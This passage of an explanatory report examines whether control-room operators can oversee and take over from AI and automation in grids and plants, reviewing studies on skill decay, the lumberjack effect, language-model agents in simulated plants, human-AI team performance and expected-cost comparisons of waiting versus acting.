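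Utilities have started cautiously. GridOptions, one of the first AI decision aids in a transmission control room, offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves them in full control, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). Choosing between plans may keep operators more involved than a single proposal with an "accept" button, although all the plans could be based on the same mistake about the grid. A utility could test this by recording how often its operators reject plans and checking afterwards which accepted and rejected plans were right.

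## Can operators still take over when the automation fails?

A dispatcher who rejects an AI's plan, or whose AI stops working during a disturbance, has to handle the fault without its help. Human oversight therefore depends on operators being able to take over. In laboratory experiments, people tend to take over less effectively the more the machine was doing beforehand, but a study of licensed nuclear crews found no such effect. Neither kind of study has followed operators through years of working with an AI.

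### What automation leaves to the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about process plants, makes the classic argument for doubting that operators can take over. It starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates every task that can be specified in advance. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't automate, and also has to monitor the automatic system and step in when it can't handle a situation. On a distribution grid, the software would handle an ordinary short circuit, leaving the dispatcher to deal with harder cases, such as a storm with four faults and a failed radio link.

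Taking over takes manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. If the plant then responds oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than normal operation.

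Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way, because people best remember what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mostly by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching can't replace. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never have those skills.

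An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant, including what is likely to happen next and what to do about it. In manually controlled plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who has only been monitoring may lack it, and would then have to act on very little information if the automation suddenly failed. Arriving 15 to 30 minutes early was a working habit, and the figure is not a measured takeover time, but many line overloads allow no longer than that for the whole response.

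Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, it has to use methods and work at a pace they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. This requirement would be hard to meet with a learned controller, which has no readable rule.

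Bainbridge concluded that, ironically, the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training, because its operators get so little practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or a simulator if that was impossible. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so operators need to learn general ways of solving problems as well as set responses. Bainbridge accepted that only a reliable automatic response would work for failures that develop within seconds.

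Much of this is reasoning from general psychology, with little data from working plants. How well it applies depends on how often operators have to act. Bainbridge noted that frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice, so a dispatcher who handles feeder faults every week should keep more skill than a nuclear operator whose plant runs quietly for months. An AI that took over the weekly faults would remove that practice.

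### Is it easier to notice a failure when you are in control?

*Is Something Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of mostly aviation research, found sparse and contradictory evidence on whether people detect failures better when they control a system than when they watch a machine control it. They should do better when in control if taking part keeps them alert.

In experiments by Parasuraman and others, people detected 70 per cent of engine malfunctions when they did the engine task by hand, but less than 40 per cent when they monitored an automatic system doing it. Over several years, Kessel and Wickens also found that people who controlled a simple tracking task noticed changes in it faster than people who only watched.

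Ephrath and Curry found the opposite with 15 professional pilots landing a simulated aircraft in zero visibility. All the failures the pilots missed were on an axis they were flying by hand rather than one the autopilot was flying. Rouse suggested that controlling a system helps people detect a fault if it gives them a feel for the fault and leaves them enough attention to notice it, and otherwise just adds work. This explanation fits both results. A dispatcher running a complicated restoration by hand may well miss something that a colleague watching the screens would see.

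Whether operators notice a failure also depends on how the automation fails. In a study by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it steered slowly off course. A warning light reduced misses. Bainbridge had a similar concern about process plants, where automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. An AI could likewise keep voltages normal by using up the available reactors one after another, so that the grid would still look normal to a dispatcher when there were no reactors left to switch.

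The type of diagnostic aid people use may affect how well they work without it. Kerstholt and Passenier gave 30 maritime students one of two aids for diagnosing faults in a ship's systems. The fully automatic aid diagnosed the problem by itself, while the interactive aid required the student to enter values from the affected systems. Both gave the same advice, but students with the automatic aid took more wrong actions. After the researchers removed the aids, students who had used the interactive one also solved problems more systematically.

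### The higher the tree, the harder it falls

Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to improve performance while the automation works and worsen it after a failure. This is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend it against the nuclear study described below. In 2014, three of these four researchers had already tested it in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

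For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the degrees of automation and the results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means the measure rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
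| Performance when a person takes over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

All the results are in the expected direction, but those for workload and awareness are only borderline statistically significant. The numbers measure how consistent the pattern was, not how large it was, so −0.34 doesn't mean people performed 34 per cent worse. Only five of the nine experiments on takeover showed a decline.

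The decline was steepest in experiments that compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also chooses the action. In those experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This result has become an influential reason for leaving the choice of action to people. However, the −0.90 appears to come from two experiments by overlapping research teams, including the spacecraft simulation described earlier, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

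Most participants in the 18 experiments were students who had only recently learned the task. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces.

### Licensed crews in a full nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested how the degree of automation affects operators. Eight licensed crews worked in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant, where a computerised procedure system helped them test the valves that relieve excess pressure. Each crew ran the procedure by hand and with three increasing degrees of automation.

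The test took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure then stopped because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crew could fix this by closing a separate block valve. The simulator then added a disturbance, such as a leak or an electrical fault, and finally an automatic reactor shutdown. Both events made the stuck valve a problem again, and if the crew didn't isolate it quickly, the reactor would lose coolant and cool too fast.

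The study found no effect of the degree of automation on how crews handled the failure, although under the lumberjack effect they should have done worst with the most automation. Workload didn't fall as automation increased, but awareness of the situation, as the researchers measured it, improved.

Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the study. The failure was in a valve, whereas the lumberjack effect is about failures of the automation itself. Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test both halves of the trade-off. It measured awareness by asking operators which plant readings were important, but someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators also reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, which Wickens and colleagues thought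 deserved more weight.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time or performance. They calculated that the larger data set had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect, though that figure depends on the assumed size of the effect.

The objection about the valve is only partly convincing. The automation did stop and the crews had to carry on without it, which is how many failures would look from a control room, but the procedure system never displayed false information. On a feeder, the equivalent is a switch that jams halfway through a FLISR sequence, where the dispatcher can see that the job is unfinished. If a defective sensor instead makes the software isolate the wrong section, the screen shows a completed plan, and the dispatcher first has to discover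 that it is wrong.

The criticism of the awareness measure is stronger, so the study's claim that awareness improved is doubtful. The study also found no effect on performance, and that result is harder to dismiss, especially after the second analysis.

### Why the results may differ

Licensed operators know their plant far better than students know a game they learned that morning. They also work in crews, so one person can monitor the plant while another follows the procedure. Jamieson and Skraaning argued in an earlier paper that simple and complex systems differ in kind, which would make it unsafe to extrapolate from one to the other. That warning is fair, but it also means that a result from crews following a nuclear procedure may not carry over to a lone dispatcher facing a feeder fault.

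The crews also met a stuck valve in all four runs, so after the first one they had reason to expect another, whereas utilities worry about a failure that comes after years without any. The repetition removed some of the surprise but didn't make the task easy, since many crews still didn't find the block-valve solution or apply it every time.

Small samples are hard to avoid in this work. According to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, one licensed crew took part in studies in Halden's main simulator in 2022, and seven in 2023. Students are much easier to recruit, so laboratory experiments can detect smaller effects, but their participants differ more from real operators.

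The disagreement also does little to resolve Bainbridge's long-term argument, because both kinds of study vary the automation over hours or days. This can affect people's attention and their understanding of the plant, but it can't show what happens to their skills over a career. The nuclear crews were licensed, regularly trained and experienced in running a plant, so they belonged to the generation whose skills Bainbridge expected to support the early automated systems. Good performance from them is some evidence that operators could take over from automation introduced next year, but weaker evidence about operators hired ten years after that.

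### New experiments at Halden

Researchers at Halden have since begun studying failures that involve several systems. In *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning (2024) distinguishes elementary failures from systemic ones. Elementary failures occur in the automation itself, such as a programming error or loss of power. Systemic failures arise from how the automation interacts with the plant around it. For example, a sensor may feed the automation bad data, or two automatic systems may work against each other. The mass disconnection of Virginia data centres in 2024 was a systemic failure.

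Halden's newer experiments test operators one at a time on a simulated small modular reactor, a compact design with a lot of built-in automation. In a typical scenario, the automation doesn't detect that equipment has failed and keeps making adjustments to meet its targets, which hides the failure from the operator. The researchers are studying how this affects safety and what might help. The simulator's automation is conventional, but this scenario is closer to the problem an AI controller would pose than a sudden loss of power is. Testing individuals makes recruitment easier, but the experiments don't show how a crew would work together.

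IFE, the Norwegian institute that runs the Halden project, listed the second of these experiments in the programme for the project's May 2025 meeting (IFE, 2024). The October 2026 programme (IFE, 2025) lists further work on making sense of automation, procedures that adapt to the situation, and errors in running several small reactors at once. The programmes give titles but no findings, so they don't yet help settle the argument over the lumberjack effect.

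In 2026, Bye, also at Halden, still treats the central questions as open: whether people can intervene after a long period of only monitoring, whether their skills will degrade, and whether a generation that has only ever monitored will be able to step in. He wants designers to define the operator's role from the first day of a project, and describes work with Idaho National Laboratory to do this for new nuclear plants. That work is a method for planning roles and doesn't measure how well operators take over.

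There is even less evidence for grids. Burnham's pilot study with Vermont operators aimed to test whether relying on FLISR would reduce their awareness and lead to more errors as outages became more complex. The preliminary observations suggested that awareness might suffer in the simulator, but included no comparison between operators with and without the automation.

### What a veto is worth

Under human veto, an operator has to notice that the AI is wrong before stopping it can do any good. Often the operator must then also do the AI's job. If people notice a share *d* of the AI's wrong actions and successfully take over in a share *s* of those cases, the veto prevents

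d × s

of the damage that the wrong actions would have caused. Suppose dispatchers notice 40 per cent, roughly the upper limit for people monitoring the automatic engine task, and can put things right half the time. The veto then prevents 20 per cent of the damage. Intensive practice in taking over might raise *s* to 90 per cent, but the veto would still prevent only 36 per cent, because most errors would go unnoticed. These rates are illustrative, and a dispatcher with good alarms might notice far more.

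Some vetoes take less skill than others. If FLISR is about to re-energise a line that may have fallen into a garden, the dispatcher only has to stop it. Customers wait longer for power, but a crew can check the line, and nobody needs a better plan immediately. If the AI is mishandling an overloaded line, stopping it leaves the line heating up, and the dispatcher must find another remedy before time runs out. The claim that a veto is only as useful as the operator's readiness to take over is therefore true mainly where doing nothing is dangerous.

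Requiring human approval doesn't solve this problem. An operator who rejects a proposal during an overload has to find another remedy, and one who has spent five years accepting proposals may have had no more practice at that than one who spent five years watching the AI act. The AI chooses the action in both arrangements, so both are on the side of the boundary where the meta-analysis found the steepest decline. If that finding holds for professionals, it adds to the case for having the AI only diagnose the fault, at least when the dispatcher has time to choose the remedy.

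Asking people to do the work alongside the machine can make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which operators did worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. In another study, by Sinaiko, people let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy. A dispatcher who behaved this way would veto the AI most often during a major disturbance, when there is the least time to judge whether it is wrong.

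Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea, in which a language model deliberately mixes bad advice with good so that operators always have to think. Bainbridge had warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The spacecraft experiment gives some support to both, since students who had seen an early failure checked more carefully but trusted the aid less for a while. Bye's idea seems reckless in a live control room, because an operator might accept the bad advice. It would be much better to try it in a simulator.

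A utility can test its operators' readiness by switching off the AI in a simulator and timing them on faults they have not rehearsed. It would need to test them before introducing the AI and again every year or so, because a good result right after installation is little evidence of whether skills will decay. Before NSTAR automated its switching, its dispatchers usually finished in under five minutes, which provides a baseline. Timing today's dispatchers on the same feeders with the software turned off would directly test Bainbridge's argument.

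## How do AI operators and human-AI teams compare with people working alone?

Whether an AI should have authority over a plant also depends on how well it does the job. A direct test would give the same faults to people alone, to an AI alone and to people using the AI's advice. None of the studies below tests all three on a plant or a grid. The tests of AI alone include no human operators, and the control-room experiment on teams doesn't test an AI working alone. Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations. Companies have put AI in direct control of real equipment, but in the best-known cases the AI's job was to save energy during normal operation, not to respond to faults.

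### A language model runs a simulated chemical plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested language models on a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor, then separates out the acetone in a distillation column. The plant has eight conventional control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of pumps (one running and one on standby in each pair) and 11 automatic safety functions, six of which stop the plant. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, including failed pumps, a leaking drum, a stuck heater, a pressure sensor that reads too low, and lost cooling in the condenser, which turns vapour from the column back into liquid.

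When a fault occurs, a statistical monitor detects that the measurements no longer fit normal operation. The software ranks the likely causes and looks up the relevant equipment in a plant database. A language model then proposes up to three commands, such as starting a standby pump, cutting the feed or changing a controller's target. The model can't change or bypass the safety functions.

The researchers compared five ways of handling a language model's proposals. The first had no check, so the plant carried out the first valid command. In the second, another call to the same model judged the proposal. In the third, a digital twin (a simulation of the plant) predicted the proposal's effects over the next 30 minutes. The fourth applied fixed rules, which required evidence from trusted measurements, a named hazard and compliance with operating procedures. The fifth added a 30-minute prediction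 to those rules. Under all four checks, the model could revise a rejected proposal up to three times.

With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The table gives the number of stops with each model and check. GPT-5 nano appears twice because the researchers first let it decide again every five minutes during a fault, and later only when something new happened, as with the other three models.

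| Check on proposals | GPT-5 nano, every five minutes | GPT-5 nano, on new events | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second language-model call | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and prediction | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Every combination did better than leaving the plant alone, but no check was best throughout. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance. The clearest improvement came from applying the fixed rules to Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. Without a check, it did nothing in all four scenarios where a single pump had failed, but with the rules it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. A check that only rejects proposals can't make a model act, so the benefit probably came from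 the form the model had to fill in and the feedback it received.

The baseline of 18 stops comes from a plant where nobody responds, which is much easier to beat than a trained operator. A person would probably start the standby pump too, and a simple automatic rule could do the same. Every scenario contains a fault, even if only a biased sensor, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would disturb a healthy plant.

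Vyas and Mercangöz also paused the simulated plant while the AI was deciding. GPT-5 nano took an average of 8 seconds per decision with no check, 28 with the fixed rules and 118 with the digital twin. Mistral 7B with the digital twin took 405 seconds on the researchers' own hardware. If the pump that returns condensed liquid to the column fails and nobody acts, the plant stops about seven minutes later. Mistral's decision would have taken nearly all of that time, not counting the minute or two needed to detect the fault. An AI operator, like a person, can therefore take too long to decide, though faster hardware would help only the AI.

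### Setting a reactor's power

Success rates were much higher on a narrower task. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to change the power of a simulated nuclear reactor. The model receives the current and target power and writes six numbers, which set the position, timing and speed of two banks of control rods. The simulator carries out the command and reports the final power. The researchers tested each version of the model in 2,000 runs.

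| Training scenarios | Runs within 5% of the target power | Runs within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 83.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 97.4% | 92.0% |

The version trained on 100,000 scenarios had a mean power error of 0.61 per cent, and its error never exceeded 10 per cent. A simple formula with six hand-tuned settings came within 5 per cent in 75.8 per cent of runs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a weak baseline and that modern control methods would do better.

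The overall success rate of 97.4 per cent depends on the mix of tasks. The model succeeded in every run that called for a power change of more than 10 per cent, but in only 86 per cent of runs with smaller changes, so only about a fifth of the runs must have been small changes. At a plant that mostly made small adjustments, the rate would be closer to 86 per cent. Even that figure may overstate the model's skill, because if the target is 3 per cent above the current power, leaving the rods alone already counts as a success.

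More importantly, nothing goes wrong in these tests. The rods always start in the same position, the sensors are always right, and the model issues one command without seeing what happens next. It also relied on a single rod bank in about 95 per cent of runs, although only 60 per cent of its training examples did so. Lee and colleagues think this suggests that it found the most reliable method. But if that bank jammed, the model would need manoeuvres it rarely uses, and the tests don't show whether it could carry them out.

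### Searching a grid for dangerous outages

Grid operators need to know which combinations of failures would overload the remaining lines. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find the 20 worst double outages on a small test grid. The grid has 46 lines that could fail, which makes 1,035 possible pairs, but a model could simulate only 80 of them and had to use screening tools to choose which. Such a limit is realistic for a large grid, since 5,000 lines would make about 12.5 million pairs.

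| Method | Share of the 20 worst outages both simulated and reported |
|---|---|
| Choose pairs of lines that are already heavily loaded | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Choose at random | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Command-R-35B | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1% |

GPT-5.5 found about six of the 20 on average, while a one-line rule found about ten. The AI could have matched that result by relying on its tool that applies the rule. Its results varied widely between the eight versions of the grid. The test is weak evidence about live control, because the agents had no deadline and the simplified calculation ignores voltage. A grid program that ignores voltage would have missed the cause of the Iberian blackout.

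Learned controllers built for one grid task have done better than general language models. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that relieves overloaded lines by reconnecting them at substations. The agent learned by trial and error in a simulated grid with 118 substations and won a 2022 competition run by the French operator RTE. Adding it to a conventional program that adjusts generators raised the survival rate in the competition's scenarios from 75 to 82 per cent and cut the cost of those adjustments by 60 per cent.

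Fuxjäger and colleagues then tested what would happen if the wind forecast behind the agent's plan was wrong. More than three-quarters of its switching actions still reduced the overloads, but a few made them far worse than doing nothing would have. An average would hide those few cases, which are the ones that could black out a region. The paper mentions earlier agents that outperformed humans at reconnecting a grid, but its own tests compare the agent only with other programs.

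### Mistakes that recur

In the chemical plant, the most serious mistakes came from correcting one reading in a way that made something else worse. In one scenario, the drum that collects condensed liquid was leaking. GPT-5 nano, with no check, lowered the drum's target level, so the controller drained it faster. The plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began, but would have run for 36 minutes if nobody had acted. In another scenario, a vent for hydrogen gradually lost capacity. The AI repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure target, which left the drum short of liquid. The plant stopped about four hours into the run, after the original fault had gone.

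More information did not reliably fix this. Vyas and Mercangöz repeated six failed scenarios with an operating manual and extra descriptions of how the plant behaves, and also tried the larger GPT-5 mini. In several runs, both models still proposed pumping more liquid out of a drum that was already emptying, even when they had the relevant facts. Both are small models, and stronger ones would probably do better.

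Diagnosis was another weak point. When the monitor first confirmed a problem, GPT-5 nano ranked a true fault first in 15 of the 20 scenarios, GPT-5 mini did so in 18, and a simple program that matched symptoms to a list did so in 14. All three ranked a true fault in their top three in every scenario. They often confused faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted vent and a faulty pressure sensor. An AI is therefore prone to confusing a real fault with a false signal, which a human check is supposed to tell apart.

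On the grid benchmark, the agents often failed to complete the task. Mistral-Nemo used about a third of its allowed simulations and requested some of them twice. Command-R found 13 per cent of the worst outages but seldom submitted its list, so it got credit for only 2 per cent. The benchmark also let agents adjust generators to reduce the overloads. A scripted program reduced them by 7.7 per cent this way, but no language model tried it.

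Some failures occur regardless of the AI's judgement. In the four scenarios where the condenser lost its cooling, the researchers found no single permitted action that kept the plant within its limits. A safe shutdown may have been the best result available, although a combination of actions might have worked.

### AI advice in a simulated control room

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested people running a simulated formaldehyde plant with and without AI advice. Each of the 47 participants worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first two, pressure in a methanol tank dropped and they had to restore it by hand. In the third, a temperature control failed, then a second problem in the reactor set off a flood of alarms.

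Both groups had written procedures on screen. One group also had an AI that named the probable cause, sometimes before the alarm sounded, and listed the steps to take. For some steps, a learned controller suggested an exact setting. The screen showed that setting only if it fell within a range calculated by a separate model built on expert knowledge. Otherwise, it showed the range. The participants made every adjustment themselves, so this setup counts as human approval.

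The group with AI advice reacted faster, recovered the plant sooner, had fewer alarms, kept closer to the recommended procedure and reported a lower workload. But the two groups recovered the plant about equally often and with similar consequences. Abbas and colleagues observed that, during the flood of alarms, people with the AI found it difficult to recover the plant and to follow the suggested settings precisely.

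The paper reports two results inconsistently. Its abstract reports that the AI increased people's awareness of the situation, but the detailed comparison finds lower awareness with the AI. Overall performance was also better without the AI, but the paper defines this score in one place as how quickly people recovered the plant and in another as how correctly they stabilised it. Under the first definition, the score would contradict the finding that the AI group recovered faster. The safest conclusion is that the advice saved time without clearly improving the outcome. If a fault leaves only a few minutes to act, the time saved could still prevent damage.

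Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used a support system to choose the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. With the system, they made 25 per cent fewer errors and took 25 per cent less time. The benefit looks clearer than in an experiment where people also had to recover the plant, perhaps because choosing a procedure is only the first step.

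### Are people and AI better together?

A much larger body of evidence comes from outside control rooms. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly

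g = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation

A g of 0.5 means that the team scored half a standard deviation higher. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Human-AI teams did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks.

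| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identify birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest this is because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it. People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews overruled the AI at the wrong times. If this carries over to control rooms, human approval would help most where dispatchers still know more than the AI, and could do harm once the AI is clearly better.

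*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) found the same pattern with newer systems. It covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (−0.35). However, only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

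These experiments resemble one part of an operator's job. In about 85 per cent of the results in the 2024 review, people chose from a fixed set of options, much as a dispatcher does when deciding which section of a feeder is faulty. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to human approval. But the participants were often students or online workers judging separate cases, while an operator's action changes the plant and therefore the next decision. The scores also count every error equally, so a team that was slightly less accurate than the AI would score worse even if it avoided the AI's few disastrous mistakes.

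The comparison with the better of the two is also strict, because the researchers could see afterwards which had done better, while a utility facing an unfamiliar fault can't know this in advance. Results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor predictor for any particular control room.

Dividing a task between people and AI may work better than having both make the same decision. Only three experiments in the 2024 review divided the task this way, too few to draw a conclusion. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams with some division of labour did better, though other differences between the experiments could explain this. In a control room, the AI might search thousands of possible outages while the dispatcher chooses a remedy for those it finds.

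### AI in direct control of real plants

From 2016, Google's machine-learning system recommended settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. The operators found that this took too much effort and supervision, so by 2018 Google had given the system direct control. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors and chose the settings that it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. A local control system checked the commands again before applying them, and operators could switch back to conventional control at any time. Google reported energy savings of around 30 per cent.

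ENEOS Materials made a similar change at a chemical plant in Japan, where operators had adjusted some valves on a distillation column by hand because conventional controllers could not manage them. In early 2022 a machine-learning controller from the automation company Yokogawa ran these valves for 35 days. ENEOS Materials adopted it permanently in 2023, and the companies reported that the controller used 40 per cent less steam than manual control.

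These cases show that AI can operate real equipment for long periods. But both systems do regulatory control, the job of Bye's innermost loop. The figures also come from the companies that built or used the systems, and they measure savings, not how often the AI chose a harmful setting. The cases are weak evidence about an AI that must diagnose an unfamiliar fault, but they suggest that companies can move gradually from human approval to direct AI control.

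### What grid operators let AI do

Grid operators have been more cautious. Idaho National Laboratory's *SI-Assisted Fault Detection*, updated in February 2026, reviews machine learning that recognises faults from the shape of the voltage wave ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the laboratory's term for AI). The laboratory rates the technology at 7 on a nine-point readiness scale. Pilot projects and some utilities' own systems are in use, but there is little commercial adoption. The laboratory expects utilities to use these systems as passive aids for the first few years, while existing protection keeps operating independently.

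One example is AWARE, a system at the utility Southern California Edison. It looks for small irregularities in electrical measurements that may show equipment is about to fail, so that the utility can repair it first. A false alarm may send a crew out unnecessarily, but it doesn't cut off anyone's power.

Idaho National Laboratory acknowledges that waiting for a person limits AI's speed advantage. Letting an AI trip equipment by itself would require much more evidence and testing. The system would also need checking when the grid changes, because a model trained on a feeder with no local generation may become unreliable after customers install solar panels.

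Dispatchers also make the decisions at ERCOT and with GridOptions. None of these accounts describes an AI controller that switches a transmission grid without a person's approval. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, a July 2026 survey by Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, helps explain the caution. It finds that AI agents for power systems and three other fields lack safety guarantees for unfamiliar conditions, standard tests of trustworthiness, and adequate human oversight.

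### How far is this from a safety function?

International standards for industrial safety functions, such as an automatic shutdown, set four levels of reliability. Each level limits the chance that the function fails when the plant needs it. If an AI passes *n* representative tests without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below *p* when

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p

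| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure must be below | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

The reactor-control model missed the 5 per cent band in 53 of its 2,000 runs, or about one in 38. If each miss counted as a failure, the model would satisfy only the lowest level. If only errors above 10 per cent counted, it would have no failures in 2,000 runs, enough for level 2 but not level 3. That result applies only to conditions like those in the test, with working sensors and rods. The best agents in the chemical plant failed to prevent a stop in 5 of 20 scenarios, which would not satisfy any level.

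However, the agents in the chemical plant did not replace its safety functions, which still shut the plant down when the agents failed. An agent can make a plant safer without meeting these standards if it reduces how often the plant needs an automatic shutdown. Suppose a plant has ten serious faults a year, and nine would lead to an automatic shutdown without an agent but only four would with one. If the shutdown fails once in 1,000 times, the agent reduces the expected number of dangerous failures from 0.009 to 0.004 a year. This benefit depends on the agent being unable to disable the shutdown and on its own mistakes not causing too many new emergencies.

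### New weaknesses in microgrids

A microgrid is a group of local customers and power sources that can disconnect from the main grid and run on its own. Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Organising AI for safety* that an AI controller can make a microgrid vulnerable even if no component breaks and nothing outside disturbs it. Testing the AI in isolation wouldn't reveal this, because the weakness comes from how the AI interacts with other equipment and the people who maintain it.

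They propose examining five features of a design: how complex the system's behaviour is, how tightly its parts depend on each other, whether control is central or spread out, how quickly conditions change, and how well the controllers can adapt. The first two come from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory holds that accidents are likely in systems where parts interact in unexpected ways and one event quickly leads to another. An AI could make the parts less tightly dependent by adjusting to a disturbance where a fixed rule would trip the equipment. But it could make the system's behaviour more complex, because its designers don't specify in advance how it will respond to each input.

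Suppose one AI manages a microgrid's battery, decides which customers to disconnect when power is short, and chooses when to separate from the main grid. A false voltage reading could lead it to separate needlessly, drain the battery and cut customers off. With three independent controllers, the same reading might affect only one of those decisions. If many microgrids used the same AI, they might all separate at once, much as the Virginia data centres did.

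An AI is also less able than a person to improvise. Gazos and colleagues note that any controller, human or automatic, relies on a model of the system it controls. An experienced operator can abandon that model when events stop making sense, while an AI is limited by its training data. Their paper is a desk study of proposed designs, so it identifies possible weaknesses but doesn't measure how often they cause failures. It also implies that the people who train and update the AI take on some of the operator's responsibility for safety. A data scientist who retrains the controller without the records of a rare storm could create a fault that stays hidden until the next such storm.

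## How can the choice between waiting and acting be calculated?

One way to choose between acting at once and waiting for approval is to multiply the loss from each kind of mistake by its probability, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the lower total. Good estimates of these losses and probabilities are hard to find.

### The basic comparison

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should handle a failure-detection task. An engineer needs the probability of a failure, the rates at which each decider misses real failures and raises false alarms, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. If right decisions cost nothing, each decider's expected cost per fault signal is

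P × (miss rate) × M + (1 − P) × (false-action rate) × W

where P is the chance that the signal is real, M is the cost of a missed fault and W is the cost of a false action.

Suppose an operator working alone misses 10 per cent of real faults and acts on 1 per cent of false signals, while an AI misses 2 per cent and acts on 5 per cent. Either mistake costs 100. If half of the signals are real, the operator's mistakes cost an average of 5.5 per signal and the AI's cost 3.5. If only one signal in 11 is real, the averages are 1.8 for the operator and 4.7 for the AI. The costs are equal when a third of the signals are real, so the better choice depends on the plant's share of real signals as well as on how accurate the operator and the AI are.

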